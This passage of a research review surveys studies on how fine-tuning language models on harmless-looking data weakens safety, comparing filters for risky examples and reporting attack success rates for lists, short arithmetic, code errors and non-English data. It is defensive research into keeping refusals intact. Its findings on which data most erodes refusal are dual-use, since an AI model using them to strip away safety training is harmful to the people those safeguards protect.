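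Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, are more pessimistic about filtering by any method. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained the model again. Choosing the examples with activation scores, an LLM judge or curvature-corrected gradients rarely worked better than deleting examples at random.

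Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples that scored highest for refusal made the model refuse less often, which suggests that refusals depend on particular training data more than most habits do. This is encouraging for safety filters, although the deleted examples were ones that teach refusal, not harmless ones that weaken it. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits were already part of the model's assistant persona and that almost any chat data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced several of them. If a general willingness to comply works the same way, no filter could remove all the damage, and SafeTulu's remaining ASR of 30% to 41% in the small models would be unsurprising.

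An easier test mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%. Choosing them with curvature-corrected gradients lowered it to 12.2%, with an activation score to 2.7%, and with the LLM judge to zero. This test suits a judge because risky financial advice is recognisable from the text. The judge had much less to find in Tulu 3, where most examples look harmless.

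## What high-scoring examples have in common

Several teams have read their highest-scoring examples to find out what makes harmless-looking data damaging, and they found different things. Zhang and colleagues found open-ended questions with long answers, while He and colleagues found many lists and mathematics questions. The filter that Reddy and colleagues ran on Tulu 3 tended to select failed computer programs, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems.

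| Type | Invented example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| List | A request for three uses for old jars, with a numbered answer | He and colleagues |
| Short calculation | "Convert 3 kilometres to metres", answered "3,000 metres" | He and colleagues |
| Open-ended question | "What makes a good neighbour?", answered with two paragraphs of opinion | Zhang and colleagues |
| Execution error | A solution whose first program crashes because a variable has no value, followed by a corrected program | Reddy and colleagues |
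| Simple coding task | "Write a Python function that reverses a word", answered with three lines of code | Reddy and colleagues |
| Narrative arithmetic | Ana has 12 plums, gives away 5 and buys 3, so she has 12 − 5 + 3 = 10 | Reddy and colleagues |

Some of the top-ranked examples are less innocent. One of the Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues print explains how to skip school by faking a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb.

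### Lists and mathematics

The evidence is best for lists, because He and colleagues tested them as well as counted them. When the reference answers were about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples were requests for a list. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began like a list. They then picked Alpaca examples by keyword, without using their score, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 at a time.

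| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% ± 8.6 |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% ± 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.3% ± 10.0 |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% ± 5.4 |

The last row is the most informative because the questions stayed the same and only the format of the answers changed, for instance by adding "1." at the start. He and colleagues suggest that such training shifts the opening of the model's responses away from "I'm sorry". This fits Zhang and colleagues' measurements, in which training on their high-risk examples changed the model's predictions on harmful prompts most at the first few tokens.

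The top 100 Alpaca examples chosen with Llama 2 also did more damage than random ones to Llama 3 8B (43.3% against 25.9%) and Gemma 7B (48.8% against 34.2%).

The harm may come from the examples being alike, though, rather than from the list format itself. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that a model overfits when its training examples are all alike. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activation, without using harmful examples as a reference, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. The resulting model gave harmful responses 56.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful answers. But this result fits both explanations, because the examples in the cluster were alike and were also lists. The rewriting experiment has the same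 problem, since it made the answers more alike as well as turning them into lists. Training on an equally tight cluster without lists, such as coding questions, would help separate the two explanations.

The findings on mathematics seem to conflict. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 random school problems from GSM8K led to an attack success rate of 41.0%, about three times the rate for random Alpaca examples. Yet Reddy and colleagues' filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, the lowest share of any part of Tulu 3 they list.

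The two studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of mathematics. The keywords for the Alpaca test included "Calculate" and "Convert", which pick out short calculations, while NuminaMath's solutions contain long reasoning and often involve running code. The filter removed 19.4% of a Tulu 3 subset based on GSM8K, which is only about average for the whole dataset. So the studies still disagree about school arithmetic, but less than they do about mathematics in general.

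The choice of reference answers also affects which examples score highly. When He and colleagues took the reference answers from hate speech instead of illegal activities, with the same model, data and formula, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were mathematics or unit conversions. Lists and mathematics both did damage when tested directly, so each set of reference answers probably finds only some of the risky data.

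### Long answers or short ones

Three teams looked at answer length in Dolly and reached different conclusions. In Zhang and colleagues' rankings, the 1,000 riskiest examples had much longer answers than the 1,000 safest. The risky group contained far more brainstorming and open questions, while the safe group was mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Bach and colleagues found that terse answers, many of them to classification tasks, did the most damage. Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship with length.

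The scoring methods are a more likely cause of this difference than the dataset or the models. All three teams used Dolly, so the dataset can't explain it. The models can't explain all of it, because Zhang's and Bach's teams both fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bach and colleagues selected examples by the size of their gradients, which tend to be larger for short responses. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more an answer resembles detailed harmful answers than refusals, so a long, detailed answer may score high partly because of its length.

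Each example in Dolly has a category label, so a direct test would be easy. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on 1,000 classification examples and another on 1,000 brainstorming examples, then count both refusals and harmful responses, in case the judge misses very short harmful answers.

Length doesn't explain Reddy and colleagues' results. In six of 11 major subsets, the examples their filter removed were at least 20% shorter than the ones it kept. The removed examples were within 5% of the length of the kept ones in four subsets and 11% longer in the last.

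### Patterns in the Tulu 3 filter

Reddy and colleagues looked for words and word pairs that were unusually common in the removed or the kept examples of each subset. They calculated a relative rate for each type by dividing the share of that type that the filter removed by the share of the whole subset that it removed. The last column below is the relative rate multiplied by the subset's removal rate.

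| Subset | Type of example | Relative rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python execution error | 1.71 | 13.5% |
| PersonaHub | "Write a Python function" | 1.74 | 16.0% |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus | 0.51 | 4.7% |
| CodeAlpaca | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | 30.3% |
| CodeAlpaca | Answer with runnable code | 0.89 | 15.4% |
| PersonaMath | Algebra | 0.70 | 12.0% |
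| WildChat | English | 1.46 | 27.3% |
| Aya | English | 1.73 | 20.2% |

The last column weakens one of the paper's main suggestions, that execution errors are an overlooked source of lost safety. The filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, so a NuminaMath example with an execution error was less likely to be removed than an average example. The same is true of the simple Python tasks. Reddy and colleagues give no removal rate for narrative arithmetic. They also found no clear pattern in many subsets, so the table shows the trends that stood out in a wide search, and some may be due to chance.

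They tentatively suggest that direct answers teach a habit of immediate compliance. This explanation fits the arithmetic and the simple functions, but not CodeAlpaca, where the filter removed long discussions more often than runnable code. The removed CodeAlpaca example they print asks for a detailed, step-by-step guide to building a web service, which is closer to He and colleagues' lists.

The filter reacts to something the LLM judge does not. The table compares how much of each mathematics subset the two methods removed.

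| Subset | Gradient filter | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| GSM8K-based | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| PersonaMath | 17.2% | 15.6% |

The judge's nearly equal rates probably come from its random tie-breaking, whereas the gradients differed between one kind of mathematics and another. That doesn't prove that the kind with the higher rate is riskier, because a difference in style unrelated to safety could also produce uneven rates.

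### Why removing refusals did not backfire

The filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak, including some plain refusals. One of these answers a request about illegal pornography with "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." The models trained on SafeTulu were harder to attack, even though deleting such examples should make a model less safe.

The gradient filter probably flagged refusals because it has no safe references to subtract. The LLM judge removed 32.8% of WildJailbreak and 44.3% of WildGuardMix, and the gradient filter removed slightly less of WildGuardMix (41.0%). Since the judge's filtering did little for safety, SafeTulu's advantage must come from which of these examples the gradient filter removed, or from the other data it removed.

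The lost refusals may also have mattered little, because more than 60% of WildJailbreak remained and the dataset may contain thousands of near-identical refusals. The removed examples were 21% shorter on average, so the filter may have kept the fuller refusals. In one that it kept, the assistant declines to help with a dogfight and suggests legal ways to spend time with dogs. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts with helpful answers, and removing some of those could make a model more cautious.

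Researchers could test whether deleting this data was a mistake by putting the removed WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix examples back into SafeTulu and retraining. If ASR fell further, the filter should exempt refusals.

### English and other languages

The filter removed English examples more often than those in other major languages, even in Aya, where English makes up only 6.7% of the data. This seems to conflict with *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, in which Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues found that training in other languages often does more damage than training in English. They translated the same 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful English prompts.

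| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The examples have the same meaning in every column, so the topic can't explain the differences. The effect also depends on the language of the test. After training on Portuguese, the larger Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before, although training in other languages generally made it comply less often in English. Poor translation may explain some of the results for Irish, where reviewers judged 17% of the sampled translations inaccurate. The rate was no higher than 2% for any other language.

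Reddy and colleagues suggest that their result differs because Tulu 3 is unusually clean. The language of the reference answers seems a simpler explanation. If the unsafe answers are in English, English training examples will tend to have gradients more similar to theirs, regardless of their effect on safety. Translating the references into Hindi and scoring the data again would test this. Until someone does, a low score for a Hindi example is poor evidence that it's safe.

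### Similarity to the original safety training

An example's risk may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In their main experiments, Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from Llama 2, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and 5,000 safety examples. They chose either the safety examples whose activations were most similar to those of the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random set. The table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum's conversation summaries.

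| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safer model in all four rows of the table, and again with only 1,000 safety examples. The effect is modest, however. The largest gap is 10.3 points, and some of it probably existed before fine-tuning, when the 13B models averaged 16.7% harmful responses with similar safety data and 10.3% with dissimilar data. The amount of safety data mattered more. Using all 7,774 examples lowered the harmful response rate to 32.3% for the 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca.

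This appears to contradict bi-directional anchoring and LARF, which treat similarity to refusals as a sign that an example is safe. Both can be true, because Hsiung and colleagues changed the safety training and kept the fine-tuning data fixed, while the scores rank different fine-tuning examples for one finished model. Their result doesn't identify which Alpaca examples damage safety, but it suggests that the same dataset could be riskier for one model than for another because of safety training that the developer may never see.

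### Removing one type at a time

Apart from He and colleagues' tests of lists and mathematics, the patterns in flagged examples are correlations. Execution errors might be common among the removed examples because they do damage, or because they occur in conversations that the filter removes for some other reason. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) looks for links between attack success and dataset features such as toxicity and semantic similarity, but it is hard to isolate a cause because whole datasets differ in many ways at once.

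The missing test is to remove one type of example, retrain the model and measure ASR. Reddy and colleagues propose doing this for NuminaMath's execution errors, and their released data makes it possible. The retrained model should be compared with one trained after removing the same number of error-free NuminaMath examples, matched for length. He and colleagues' tests show that training only on lists is harmful, but they don't test whether deleting lists from a large dataset would protect a model.

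The test would need many training runs. With three seeds per dataset, Reddy and colleagues' standard errors for Llama 3.2 1B were often about 1.5 points, so only a difference of about 4 points between two datasets would be clear. Their whole filter lowered that model's ASR by 7.7 points. A single type of example would have to account for more than half of that drop to be detectable, which is unlikely for something as specific as a crashed program. Twelve seeds would lower the threshold to about 2 points.

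Rewriting examples may be a more sensitive test than deleting them. Researchers could remove the failed first attempt from each NuminaMath solution and keep the corrected one, or turn narrative arithmetic into algebra. They could then train on two small datasets, one with only the original examples and the other with only the rewritten ones. The questions and the number of examples would stay the same, as in He and colleagues' list experiment, and using small datasets of a single type would make any effect easier to see.
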